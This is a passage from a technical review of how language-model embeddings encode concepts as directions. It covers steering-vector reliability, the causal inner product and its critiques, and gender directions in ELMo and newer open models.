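| Step rotated to each sentence | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
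| Mean difference | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| One fixed rotation | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

The mean difference did about as well as Freenor and Alvarez's own method, and the worst results across languages came from the fixed rotation, the most literal version of the idea that relations are rotations. Freenor and Alvarez take these results as support for methods that respect the curvature of the sphere, but the data give little reason to replace a constant shift for these changes. They also note that, when the angles are small, their method nearly reduces to averaging the points and rescaling the result.

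High cosines between predicted and actual embeddings can also be misleading. The two sentences in a BLiMP pair differ very little, so their embeddings are probably similar to begin with. A prediction that the embedding doesn't change at all would be a useful baseline for the 0.97.

### Agreement across 36 datasets

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of whether these differences point the same way in a language model. Braun extended the work in his thesis. The researchers used the 36 datasets mentioned earlier, each with two-choice questions about a behaviour such as accepting changes to one's goals or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. They gave the chat version of Llama 2 each question twice, once followed by the answer that matches the behaviour and once by the other answer.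 For each question, they then took the difference between the two embeddings at the answer token in layer 13.

For each dataset, they computed the mean of 250 differences and measured how closely each difference aligned with it. In the datasets where adding the mean to the model's embeddings changed its answers most reliably, the differences had high cosine similarity with the mean. In the least reliable datasets, the differences pointed in scattered directions, some at right angles to the mean. Across the 36 datasets, those with closer alignment tended to show a larger average effect and to have fewer test questions on which adding the mean had the opposite effect.

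Overall, about a third of the test questions moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 29 to 43 percent across seven ways of writing the prompts from which Braun and colleagues computed the vectors, and from 3 to 50 percent across individual datasets. In a dataset at 50 percent, a researcher can still compute the mean difference precisely, but it doesn't help predict which way an answer will move.

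The prompt format also changed the direction. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. The least similar were nearly perpendicular, so it would be hard to call any one vector *the* direction of the behaviour. On average, though, the vectors had similar effects on the answers.

Low agreement doesn't show that the model lacks a linear representation of the behaviour, since the mean difference may be the wrong direction. Braun found that the embeddings for the two kinds of answer overlapped along the mean difference in the least reliable datasets, but that directions from two standard classifiers separated them almost completely. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because he trained and evaluated the classifiers on the same 1,000 embeddings. These have 4,096 dimensions, and with more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can separate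 almost any two groups, even randomly chosen ones. Testing the classifiers on new questions would be more informative.

### From agreement to a concept direction

Suppose the differences for a concept do agree. The conclusion that the model encodes the concept as a direction still depends on four premises:

1. The differences agree more than those from similar edits that leave the concept alone.
2. The agreement extends to words and contexts that the researcher didn't use to estimate the direction.
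3. The swaps have nothing else in common that could produce the agreement.
4. The embeddings come from the part of the model that the conclusion is about.

Park and colleagues used random word pairs for the comparison with other edits, and such pairs are a lenient standard. Changes between similar words of the same gender would be a closer control, as with principal components.

The evidence that differences share a direction is stronger for new words than for new contexts. Park and colleagues tested each word pair on a direction estimated without that pair, but their vectors represent words without any context. Feucht and colleagues used one opening phrase for all the words in a task, and Hu and colleagues used six templates. The digit results described earlier show how much a change of context can matter, since directions estimated on one type of image were close to useless on another.

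The hardest requirement to meet is that the swaps have nothing else in common. The simplest rival explanation for a shared direction is that the swaps use the same words. If every text in a dataset changes "he" to "she", and the researcher takes the embedding at that word, every difference includes the same token change. Suppose each difference is the sum of a gender part shared by all word pairs, a part due to the particular words, and a part due to the sentence, with squared lengths of 1, 4 and 5, all at right angles. Two he–she differences from different sentences then have a cosine of (1 + 4)/10 = 0.5, while a he–she difference and a king–queen difference have a cosine of only 1/10 = 0.1. A researcher who used one word pair would therefore report five times as much agreement as one who compared different pairs, and most of it would show only that the model distinguishes "he" from "she".

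The answer words themselves could also affect Braun's results. In many of his questions the two answers are labelled A and B, and the letter that matches the behaviour varies. The differences therefore include a change of letter that points one way for some questions and the opposite way for others, which lowers the agreement for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. In a dataset where "Yes" always matched the behaviour, the change from "No" to "Yes" would raise the agreement.

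Using many word pairs, and taking the embedding at a word that the swap doesn't change, removes much of this problem. But any other change that most of the pairs share, such as a change in word frequency, remains. Park and colleagues' direction from common words to rarer synonyms could therefore account for some of the agreement between gender differences.

Narrow templates are another rival explanation, and Braun's comparison of prompt formats shows how strong their effect can be. In some formats, he put an instruction encouraging the behaviour before one version of every question and an instruction discouraging it before the other. For most datasets, the vector from 10 of these pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all of them. By the formula in the section on means, a typical single difference then has a cosine of about 0.7 with the mean, compared with about 0.2 for his standard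 prompts. But the vectors from these formats did not change the model's answers more reliably than those from the standard prompts. The differences probably agreed more because every pair in a dataset contained the same two instructions, so they shared the effect of that wording. Agreement is therefore a useful guide when comparing datasets with the same format, but it can be misleading when the formats differ.

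Much of the theory covers only the model's last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues apply to this layer, where the embedding meets the unembedding vectors. These proofs don't imply that differences should agree in the middle layers, where Braun and many others measure them. Even if all four premises hold, the differences show that the direction carries information about the concept, but not whether the model uses it.

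Differences that point in different directions are no easier to interpret, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could tell from its embeddings whether a stone was black or white only 62 to 75 percent of the time. They were 99 percent accurate at telling whether the stone belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. In this model, changing a stone from black to white moves the embedding one way on black's turns and the opposite way on white's, so averaging the differences over both players' turns would largely cancel them out. Someone who looked only for a colour direction could wrongly conclude that the model has no linear representation of the board.

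## How angles between concept vectors depend on the choice of geometry

The cosine similarity between two concept directions depends partly on the coordinates in which the model stores its vectors, which training does not determine. This matters because researchers often use cosine similarity to compare directions, such as one for gender and one for language. They take a cosine near 0 as a sign that the model represents the concepts independently, and a large one as a sign that it represents them as related.

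### One model, two angles

Park and colleagues point out that training depends on the final embeddings e(x) and the unembedding vectors u(y) only through the word probabilities, which a model computes from the dot products e(x) · u(y). Take any invertible matrix A and make two replacements:

u(y) → A u(y)
e(x) → (A⁻¹)ᵀ e(x)

The matrix (A⁻¹)ᵀ, the inverse transpose of A, cancels A in every dot product, so the model makes the same predictions as before.

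For example, suppose that the gender direction among output words is (1, 0), the language direction is (0, 1), and some context has the embedding (2, 3). Let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

| | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Language direction | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Embedding of the context | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Dot product of context and gender | 2 | 2 |
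| Dot product of context and language | 3 | 3 |
| Cosine between gender and language | 0 | 0.71 |

Gender and language are at right angles in one version and 45 degrees apart in the other, although both versions give every word the same probability in every context. The angle between the context differences grows instead, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, −1) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of −0.71. A researcher could therefore find that the two concepts overlap, are unrelated or oppose each other, depending on which version they use and whether they compare words or contexts.

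Parallel differences stay parallel under the transformation, so the claim that queen minus king points the same way as woman minus man does not depend on the coordinates. The dot product between a difference of contexts and a difference of output words also stays the same, because it equals a change in log odds. But the transformation does not preserve intermediate cosines such as 0.5, and most measurements of directional agreement in real models are intermediate.

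### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose replacing the dot product with another rule for multiplying two vectors, an inner product of the form aᵀMb. The ordinary dot product is the case in which M is the identity matrix. They derive M as follows:

1. Causally separable concepts, which can vary independently of each other, must be orthogonal. Enough such concepts would determine M almost completely, but Llama 2's vectors have 4,096 entries, and nobody has accurate directions for thousands of mutually separable concepts.
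2. Pick a token uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Knowing that it is French tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Across the vocabulary, the projections of the unembedding vectors onto the embedding directions for gender and language should therefore be uncorrelated.
3. The embedding direction for a concept is M times its unembedding direction. Let g and l be the unembedding directions for gender and language, and C the covariance matrix of all unembedding vectors. The orthogonality requirement is gᵀMl = 0, and the assumption about random tokens is gᵀMCMl = 0. If M = C⁻¹, these are the same equation.

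The resulting causal inner product is aᵀC⁻¹b. It equals the ordinary dot product of the vectors after whitening, which rescales them so that they have the same variance in every direction.

To test this on the transformed example, let the vocabulary be king = (−2, −1), queen = (0, −1), roi = (0, 1) and reine = (2, 1). Their covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). With this inverse as the metric, the inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 1 − 1 = 0, so gender and language are orthogonal again. The same happens for every choice of A, because A's effect on the covariance matrix exactly cancels its effect on the vectors.

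For contextual concept vectors, the matching formula uses C instead of its inverse, because embeddings transform the opposite way. Using C⁻¹ would generally give the wrong angles. The inner product of two differences d and d' is dᵀCd'. Since d · u(y) is the change in the score of word y, the cosine under this inner product is the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the two swaps' score changes. In the example, a gender swap changes the scores of king, queen, roi and reine by −1, 1, −1 and 1, and a language swap changes them by −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the correlation is zero.

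Some of the geometry remains arbitrary. The derivation allows a separate scale factor for each dimension, and Park and colleagues write that they have no principle for choosing these factors. They set all of them to 1. Other values would leave gender and language orthogonal but could change the angles between concepts that combine them. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Stretching the first axis by a factor of 3 turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8.

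Weighting all words in the vocabulary equally is also a choice. Suppose we weight them by frequency instead, in a corpus where the English texts are mostly about men and the French texts mostly about women, so that "king" and "reine" each have a weight of 0.4 and "queen" and "roi" each have 0.1. The correlation between the score changes is then 0.6 instead of 0. Neither value depends on A, so requiring a geometry to be independent of arbitrary coordinates still leaves more than one to choose from.

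### The heatmap of 27 concepts

Park and colleagues plotted the absolute value of the causal inner product between each pair of their 27 concept directions for Llama 2. They had scaled the directions to length 1, so these are the absolute values of cosines. Most are close to zero. The larger ones form blocks among the ten verb-form concepts and among the four language pairs. The values are also larger between capitalization ("always" to "Always") and every language pair except French–Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, while German capitalizes all nouns.

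Park and colleagues were surprised to find that the ordinary dot product already made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in Llama 2. They speculate that the starting values or the training process favour unembedding vectors with similar variance in all directions. Jiang and colleagues offer another explanation, in which a concept's embedding and unembedding directions tend to be long and aligned with each other, while the dot product between directions for different concepts has to be small. Long vectors can have a small dot product only if they are nearly orthogonal.

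The causal inner product still worked better than the ordinary dot product. Under the ordinary dot product, the direction from common words to rarer synonyms overlapped with many concepts from which it is separable, and the causal inner product greatly reduced these overlaps. In Gemma 2B, a model from Google, only the causal inner product of the two reflected the relations between concepts.

Part of the block structure could arise even if the word vectors were meaningless. If English, French and German words had unrelated vectors of equal length, French minus English and German minus French would have a cosine of −0.5, because French appears in both with opposite signs. The heatmap would show this as 0.5. The verb concepts similarly share base forms such as "accept". The overlap between capitalization and language is better evidence, because those concepts do not share a category of words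 in this way.

### Why zeros are weak evidence

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that almost any two vectors are nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions. They show that the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. For Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.016, so about 95 percent of random pairs have cosines between −0.03 and 0.03. A cosine of 0.01 between gender and language is therefore typical of two arbitrary directions.

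Whitening makes concept vectors more likely to be nearly orthogonal, because it shrinks the few dominant directions that many vectors would otherwise share. If a model has as many dimensions as words, whitening can make the differences for any two non-overlapping word pairs exactly orthogonal, whatever the words mean. Llama 2 has more tokens (32,000) than dimensions, so the effect there is only approximate.

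Golechha and colleagues mainly tested a follow-up paper by Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the method to categories such as mammals within animals. They ran the paper's code on emotions, on made-up categories of unrelated things, and with random, untrained unembedding vectors. Each time, the vectors were about as orthogonal as in the original results. Golechha and colleagues also found joy and sadness nearly orthogonal, and they argue that opposites should have a negative cosine. That result is ambiguous because joy and sadness are also both emotions. The results for made-up categories and untrained vectors are harder to dismiss, since neither has any learned conceptual structure to detect.

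Estimation error also pushes cosines towards zero. Suppose the true directions for two concepts have a cosine of 0.5, and each estimate has a cosine of 0.6 with its true direction. If the errors are unrelated, the estimates have a cosine of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18. This shrinkage matters for concepts with few word pairs, such as gender.

A good control is to randomly reassign the unembedding vectors to words and recompute the heatmap from the same word pairs. Shuffling doesn't change the covariance matrix, so the whitening stays the same, and it preserves the effect of words that two concepts share. If a zero appears in both heatmaps, it isn't evidence that the model learned to represent those concepts as independent. Overlaps that disappear after shuffling do reflect what the words mean.

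Replying to the critique, Park agreed that the hierarchy experiments had lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised paper includes shuffled vectors and a comparison with randomly chosen parent categories. The random comparison is less informative, as Lee and colleagues explain. The paper's theory predicts that mammal minus animal is orthogonal to animal. If we replace animal with an unrelated vector r of the same length as mammal, the cosine between mammal minus r and r is automatically nonzero, at about −0.71.

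Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, generalizes the idea of a control with the same covariance, arguing that a geometric statistic supports a claim about structure only if it differs from its values on random samples with the embedding's covariance. Some statistics for static embeddings pass this test. For example, the estimated local number of dimensions was 26 to 27 for word2vec and GloVe, but 61 to 71 for the random samples. A measure that other researchers had used as evidence of tree-like structure did not differ clearly from chance. Quigley did not test angles between concepts.

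Another approach is to study which concept vectors overlap, rather than which are nearly orthogonal. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, computed causal inner products for 28 language pairs and three other concepts, including gender, in three newer models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They acknowledge that whitening alone can make vectors nearly orthogonal, and report that the exceptions follow known relationships between languages. These exceptions are more informative than further near-zero values, but related languages also share spellings. If Spanish and Portuguese use the same token for a word, that token has only one unembedding vector, so some overlap may reflect shared tokens rather than a learned similarity between the languages. Some of the larger values also involved languages that the models represent poorly.

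Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested whether the directions in the covariance matrix matter. They built fake matrices with the same variances as the real one but in random directions, and used both to transfer concept vectors between languages in 17 models. Whitening with the real matrix beat a plain rotation in 50.3 percent of comparisons, and whitening with the fake ones did so in 51.0 percent. The real directions gave no advantage over random ones. However, neither kind of whitening improved on the plain rotation, so there was no benefit that the real directions could explain, and the result is weak evidence about angles between concepts.

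Acharya and colleagues also found that differences between final-layer embeddings lay mostly in directions where the unembedding vectors vary little, while differences between output words lay mostly in directions where the unembedding vectors vary a lot. This fits the causal theory. C⁻¹ divides each component of a vector by the variance in its direction, so we would expect this pattern if a concept's embedding direction is C⁻¹ times its unembedding direction. In 4 of the 17 models, though, the embedding differences lay no more in low-variance directions than random vectors did.

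### Other layers and other contexts

The theory behind the causal inner product, like the proofs about parallel differences, covers only the final layer. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers for future work, and the derivation gives no reason to expect the covariance of the unembedding vectors to define the correct angles between concept vectors there.

Even at the final layer, a single inner product may not be enough. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that two embeddings should count as close if they lead to similar predictions. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a small change d in the embedding of a text x, the divergence is approximately

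½ dᵀCₓd

where Cₓ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word after x. This resembles the causal inner product for contexts, but with weights that depend on the text. After a text for which the four words are equally likely, the gender and language differences in the example have a cosine of 0. After one for which the probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the cosine is 0.6. So the angle between gender and language can differ from one text to another, even if the two difference vectors are the same.

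### Which changes count as redescription

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that any claim about linear representations should state which changes to the vectors count as mere redescription. In mathematical terms, such a set of changes is a group, and the group acts on the vectors. The larger the group, the fewer properties survive:

| Changes that count as redescription | Properties that survive |
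|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Whether differences are parallel, and how many dimensions they span |
| Rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling, plus a shift | Also cosines between differences, principal components and their shares of the variance |
| Rotation and reflection, plus a shift | Also lengths and distances |

This is another reason to prefer the mean difference to a principal component. Computing a mean doesn't require an inner product, so if we apply an invertible linear map to the vectors, the same map transforms their mean. PCA does require one, because the direction of largest variance depends on how we measure length.

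The model's architecture limits which groups of transformations a researcher can choose. In attention, the model compares a query vector from one token with a key vector from another by a dot product. Multiplying all queries in an attention head by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves the model's output unchanged, just as for embeddings and unembedding vectors. This can change the cosines between keys, so those cosines are not properties of the function that the model computes. Some models also encode positions by rotating queries and keys, which restricts the possible matrices but does not remove the problem. Transforming the queries and keys does not affect the embeddings that pass from layer to layer, so it is not a reason to avoid measuring cosines between those embeddings.

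Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one particular set of vectors and that the angles between them are facts about that model. But they argue that a more general conclusion requires showing that the angles are stable across training runs. Their argument makes the dispute between Park and Golechha more precise, because the claim that "gender and language are orthogonal" is incomplete without a specified inner product. It does not establish which geometry is correct.

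### Vectors with a common baseline

How researchers construct the vectors can also make cosines misleading. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, computed vectors for mathematical concepts such as "group" and "metric space" in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He averaged the embeddings of texts about each concept rather than using swapped pairs. In one version, he also subtracted the average for a single baseline collection, such as texts about history and cooking or texts about generic mathematics. The mean cosine between vectors for different concepts was 0.68 to 0.84. Centring the vectors instead, by subtracting the average over all the concepts, reduced it to about zero.

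If μ_c is the mean embedding for concept c, μ̄ the average over all concepts and b the baseline, then

μ_c − b = (μ_c − μ̄) + (μ̄ − b)

The last term is the same for every concept. If this common part is at right angles to the distinctive parts, and those are at right angles to each other, two vectors have a cosine of 0.75 when the common part is about 1.7 times as long as each distinctive part. The high cosines mostly reflected what the mathematical texts shared and the baseline lacked.

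The common part also obscured real relationships. Gangloff projected texts about one concept onto the vector of a broader concept that includes it, and divided the result by the average projection of texts about the broader concept. With a single baseline, this ratio was 0.95 to 0.98 for the broader concepts and almost as high, 0.85 to 0.93, for unrelated ones. After centring, it was 0.73 to 0.81 for the broader concepts and −0.06 to 0 for unrelated ones.

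The mean cosine is about zero after centring because of the centring itself. Centred vectors add up to zero, so if n of them have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine must be −1/(n − 1). For the 136 concepts in this comparison, that is −0.007. With three concepts it is −0.5, and with two it is −1, so centring a small set makes even unrelated concepts look opposed. The angles also depend on which concepts are in the set, because these determine the average that centring subtracts.

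Swapped pairs can make two concepts look related when both swaps start from the same original. Suppose a researcher changes "king" to "queen" for gender and "king" to "roi" for language. Both differences subtract the embedding of "king", so their cosine is 0.5 even if the three embeddings are unrelated vectors of equal length. Using all four combinations ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine") avoids this. The gender vector is the average of queen minus king and reine minus roi, and the language vector is the average of roi minus king and reine minus queen. For four unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between these averages is 0.

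## What the differences show about gender

Gender can enter a text in several ways, and a concept swap may change one of them without the others. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, distinguish four:

- Lexical gender belongs to a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "Mrs.", whether or not the word refers to anyone. "Every son loves his parents" is about no particular son.
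- Referential gender is the gender that a text expresses when it refers to someone, for example with "she".
- Social gender consists of expectations. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" infer that the cousin is a woman, although no word states it.
- Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that determine the form of the words around them. The Spanish "luna" (moon) takes feminine articles and adjectives.

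Embeddings can reflect three kinds of gender: gender in a word's own meaning, gender that the context states or suggests, and grammatical gender. The readout position largely determines which of these a difference vector contains. At the swapped word, the vector includes the word's own gender, while at any other word it contains only what the model has carried over from the context. Grammatical gender usually can't be swapped. For example, "luna" has no masculine counterpart.

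### Two studies of ELMo

In 2019, two groups extended the study of gender directions from static embeddings to ELMo. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* swapped the gендered words in 400 sentences and computed the principal components of the resulting differences in the occupation words' embeddings. Two components stood out, compared with one in GloVe. The paper interprets ELMo's two components as contextual gender and occupational gender.

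Basta and colleagues instead used the embeddings at the swapped words and found one dominant component, though it was less dominant than in static embeddings.

The readout position may explain why the number of components differs. At the swapped word, all the differences share the change from a male word to a female one, which can dominate them. At an occupation word, the difference depends on how much information the model carries over from the pronoun. This may vary with the occupation, the distance between the words and whether the pronoun refers to that occupation at all, and differences that vary more tend to spread over more components.

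However, the studies used different texts and word lists, and neither compared both positions in the same sentences. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, since Basta and colleagues describe the earlier result as similar to their own because its first component also captured gender and was larger than the rest. The earlier study did not compare its components with those of random words, so it is hard to judge how unusual its second component is.

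The interpretation of that second component has a deeper problem. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding represents contextual gender and the second represents the typical gender of an occupation, with these invented values:

| Occupation | With "he" | With "she" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 0) |
| lawyer | (−1, −2) | (1, −2) | (2, 0) |

The gender associated with an occupation is the larger part of these embeddings, but subtraction removes it completely because the occupation doesn't change. It could appear in the principal components of the differences only if changing the pronoun moved "nurse" and "lawyer" differently along the second coordinate. This might happen if the model represents a female nurse as typical and a female lawyer as unusual. The component would then reflect an interaction between pronoun and occupation, rather than the occupation's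 own gender association.

The evidence for "occupational gender" is a plot in which the researchers projected the embeddings of occupation words from a few sentence pairs, not the differences between them, onto the two components. Male and female contexts separated along the first component, and words such as "lawyer" and "developer" separated from words such as "cashier" and "nurse" along the second. With only these four words, a random direction would separate the two male-typed occupations from the two female-typed ones a third of the time (in 8 of the 24 possible orders). More words would make a coincidence less likely, but the researchers call their reading qualitative and give no statistic. A proper test would correlate the projections of many occupations with stereotype ratings and repeat this for random directions.

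The evidence that embeddings carry gender information from context is much better. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* trained a classifier to predict a person's gender from the embedding of their occupation word, such as "engineer" in "the engineer went back to her home". The paper added a gender-swapped version of each of its 539 training sentences and 62 test sentences. Each occupation therefore appeared equally often with each gender, so the classifier could not succeed by learning that nurses are usually women. It still identified 95.1 percent of the men (59 of 62) and 80.6 percent of the women (50 of 62).

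These numbers don't support the paper's conclusion that ELMo represents male information more accurately than female information. The classifier predicted "male" in 71 of 124 cases, 59 correctly for men and 12 incorrectly for women. Raising its threshold for "male" would increase the accuracy for women and lower it for men without changing the embeddings. The average accuracy of 88 percent is a better measure of how much gender information from the context reaches the occupation word.

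In ELMo's training text, male pronouns outnumbered female ones even near stereotypically female occupations, where male pronouns appeared about 81,000 times and female pronouns about 36,000 times. Female pronouns made up 31 percent of the pronouns near those occupations, compared with 16 percent near stereotypically male occupations and 23 percent in the whole text. The stereotypically female occupations were therefore associated with women only relative to the text's average.

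### Low projections and strong stereotypes

Basta and colleagues computed their direct bias score for ELMo (0.03, not directly comparable with word2vec's 0.08) from sentences that named a profession but contained none of their gendered words. The score therefore concerns the gender associated with the profession, while the classifier above measured gender stated by the context. They also tried three measures that don't use a gender direction:

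| Measure | ELMo | Static embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of two clusters at separating male-typed from female-typed words | 70% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy of a trained classifier on such words | 86% | 89–98% |
| Correlation between a profession's bias and the stereotypes of its nearest neighbours | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The word lists include "bridal" and "diet" on the female side and "cigar" and "teammates" on the male side. The range for the static classifier covers embeddings with and without bias correction, while the other static figures are for uncorrected embeddings.

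ELMo looks much less stereotyped than static embeddings by the clustering measure, but more stereotyped by the neighbour measure. Part of the difference may come from the sampling. Each run used one random sentence per word, so the clustering had to separate words despite variation between sentences. Averaging each word's embeddings over many sentences would reduce that variation and might raise the clustering accuracy.

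The neighbour result also has an explanation that doesn't involve gender. Nannies and nurses both look after people, so their embeddings would probably be close even if the model had no information about who does these jobs. Similar neighbours are therefore not enough to establish stereotypes, although a low average projection doesn't rule them out. To establish them, it helps to test whether a gender direction predicts something the researchers didn't use to construct it.

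### A gender direction in four language models

An and colleagues ran such a test on four open models from 2024 with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. They started with the ten word pairs from the 2016 study of word2vec and dropped Mary–John because they planned to test the direction on first names. For each remaining word, they took 3,000 Wikipedia sentences containing it and made a second version of each with the word's partner in its place. Each pair therefore had 6,000 contexts in two versions, such as one with "he" and one with "she". They averaged each word's embedding over these contexts, subtracted the pair's midpoint from both averages and computed the principal components of the results.

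To validate the first component, they collected 470 first names, ranging from names that almost only men have to names that almost only women have. They inserted every name into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences and averaged its embeddings. A classifier then learned from 70 percent of the names to predict whether most people with a given name are women. The researchers tested it on the other 30 percent and repeated this for five random splits. The last four columns give the accuracy of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with different inputs:

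| Model | Variance explained by first component | Full embedding | Projection on first component | Projection on second component | Projection on random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 50.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% | 74.0% | 67.8% | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 39.2% | 76.6% | 80.6% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 41.9% | 65.7% | 70.6% | 49.1% | 55.6% |

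The shares of variance are well above chance. The minimum for nine pairs is 11 percent, and An and colleagues found 17.7 percent for ten pairs of random words in Llama. Ordinary centring would have left at most eight components with nonzero shares. All nine had nonzero shares, which confirms that subtracting the midpoints kept the direction common to the pairs.

Still, the nine differences are far from parallel. If they have equal lengths and the first component explains 40 percent of their variance, their typical cosine with that component is 0.63, an angle of 51 degrees. Differences from single sentences, without the averaging over 6,000 contexts, would probably agree even less. The first component explains less than half of the variance in every model, and its share of variance doesn't measure its share of gender information, so these shares don't support An and colleagues' inference that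 it contains most of the information about gender.

The names are better evidence because they played no part in estimating the components. Always guessing "female" would be correct for 54 percent of them, and the second component and the random direction did about that well. The first component was correct for 68 to 81 percent. A direction estimated from words such as "she" and "daughter" therefore also separates male and female names, which are a different kind of word. Many studies of concept directions don't include such a test.

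In OLMo and Phi, the projection onto the gender direction, a single number, predicted gender better than the full embedding did. The projection is computed from the embedding, so it can't contain more information. The classifier trained on the full embeddings probably picked up accidental patterns, because it had only 329 names to learn from and thousands of numbers for each. Its accuracy is therefore not an upper limit, and a projection that matches it may still have lost information about gender.

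The researchers also asked each model whether a name was male or female and recorded the probability of "female". In one model, this probability had a correlation of 0.87 with the real proportion of women among people with the name, compared with 0.65 for the projection. This suggests that the model could use more information about names than the projection captured. The paper doesn't state which layer the embeddings came from, so another layer might have given a better direction.

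### From an occupation to a name

The ELMo studies measured how a pronoun changes an occupation word. An and colleagues also measured the reverse, how an occupation changes the embedding of a name. They gave the models texts such as "Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female?" and projected both mentions of the name onto the gender direction. The models read from left to right, so only the second "Jody" can reflect the occupation.

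The two mentions also differ in position and in the words around them, so "nurse" explains only part of the change between them. The researchers therefore included "person" as a neutral baseline. They tested 28 occupations from Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies in which 90.9 percent of the nurses and 21.1 percent of the comedians are women. In all four models, names had more feminine projections after stereotypically female occupations and more masculine ones after stereotypically male occupations. The probability of answering "female" changed in the same direction.

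In three of the models, occupations had less effect on the perceived gender of strongly male or female names than on that of ambiguous ones. Ordinary updating on evidence would produce this pattern in probabilities. Suppose the word "nurse" multiplies the odds that someone is a woman by 10, whatever the name. The probability then rises from 50 to 91 percent for an ambiguous name, but only from 99 to 99.9 percent for a strongly female one. So the smaller effect on "Mary" than on "Jody" need not mean that the model relies less on the occupation when the name is clear.

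"Nurse" is a weaker contextual cue to gender than "she" in the ELMo sentences, because it only makes one gender more likely, while "she" indicates the gender of the person it refers to. A shift after "nurse" can therefore reflect a reasonable statistical inference as well as a stereotype. The shift becomes a practical problem when gender affects model judgments that should depend on other things.

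### Predicting biased decisions

An and colleagues looked for such a problem by asking the models to identify people's occupations from their biographies. They took 270 biographies for each of the 28 occupations, half about women and half about men. They removed the names and gendered pronouns, then inserted each of the 470 names in turn, which took about 3.55 million prompts per model.

Each occupation has two coefficients. The bias coefficient is the correlation between how female a name is and how often the model correctly identifies the occupation of someone with that name. In Llama it was 0.68 for dietitians, so the model recognized them more often when they had female names. For pastors it was −0.55. The internal coefficient is the rank correlation between the name's projection onto the gender direction and the probability the model assigns to the correct occupation. If the direction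 is a good guide to bias, occupations with a high bias coefficient should also have a high internal coefficient.

Across the 28 occupations, the rank correlation between the two coefficients was 0.61 for Llama, 0.76 for Mistral, 0.86 for OLMo and 0.90 for Phi. These figures are imprecise because there are so few occupations, and an approximate 95 percent interval for Llama runs from 0.3 to 0.8.

The internal coefficient sometimes failed to reflect real bias, for example for nurses and journalists. For physicians and accountants, it sometimes suggested a bias that the predictions did not show. The failure for nurses is notable because nursing is one of the most familiar gender-stereotyped occupations, and the word "nurse" did move names along the same direction in the other experiment. An occupation word can therefore move names along a direction that does not reliably predict how the model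 treats people in that occupation.

The design also produces some of the correlation. A name's projection correlates with how female the name is, and an occupation's probability largely determines how often the model identifies that occupation. The two coefficients are therefore similar measurements of the same predictions. They would tend to agree even if the model's predictions depended on some other property of the name, such as its ethnicity or the people with that name in its training data, as long as that property was related to gender. Comparing names that are equally female but have different projections would be more informative.

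One biography describes a dietitian and mentions "becoming a new mom". Llama gave the correct occupation with the names Ivory, Laquinta and Bonnie, but answered "personal trainer" with Duc, Hunter and Dakota. The pronouns had been removed, but "mom" still indicated a woman, so a male name conflicted with the text, as in the example of the queen with a beard. The name changed the answer, but part of the effect may come from this conflict rather than from the name alone.

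### Grammatical gender in Spanish and French

In English, a researcher can study the gender of people without much interference from grammar. In Spanish, changing "profesor" to "profesora" changes both the person's gender and the noun's grammatical gender. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings*, Xiao and Li (2026) tried to separate the two by using nouns for things, which have only grammatical gender.

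There are no swapped pairs for such nouns, so they computed the difference between the mean embeddings of masculine and feminine nouns. They used about 6,000 nouns per language, half masculine and half feminine, and took embeddings from the final layers of four BERT-type models, two of which they tested in both languages. Each noun appeared in ten fixed templates that describe it as mentioned or observed in a text, and in sentences from Wikipedia.

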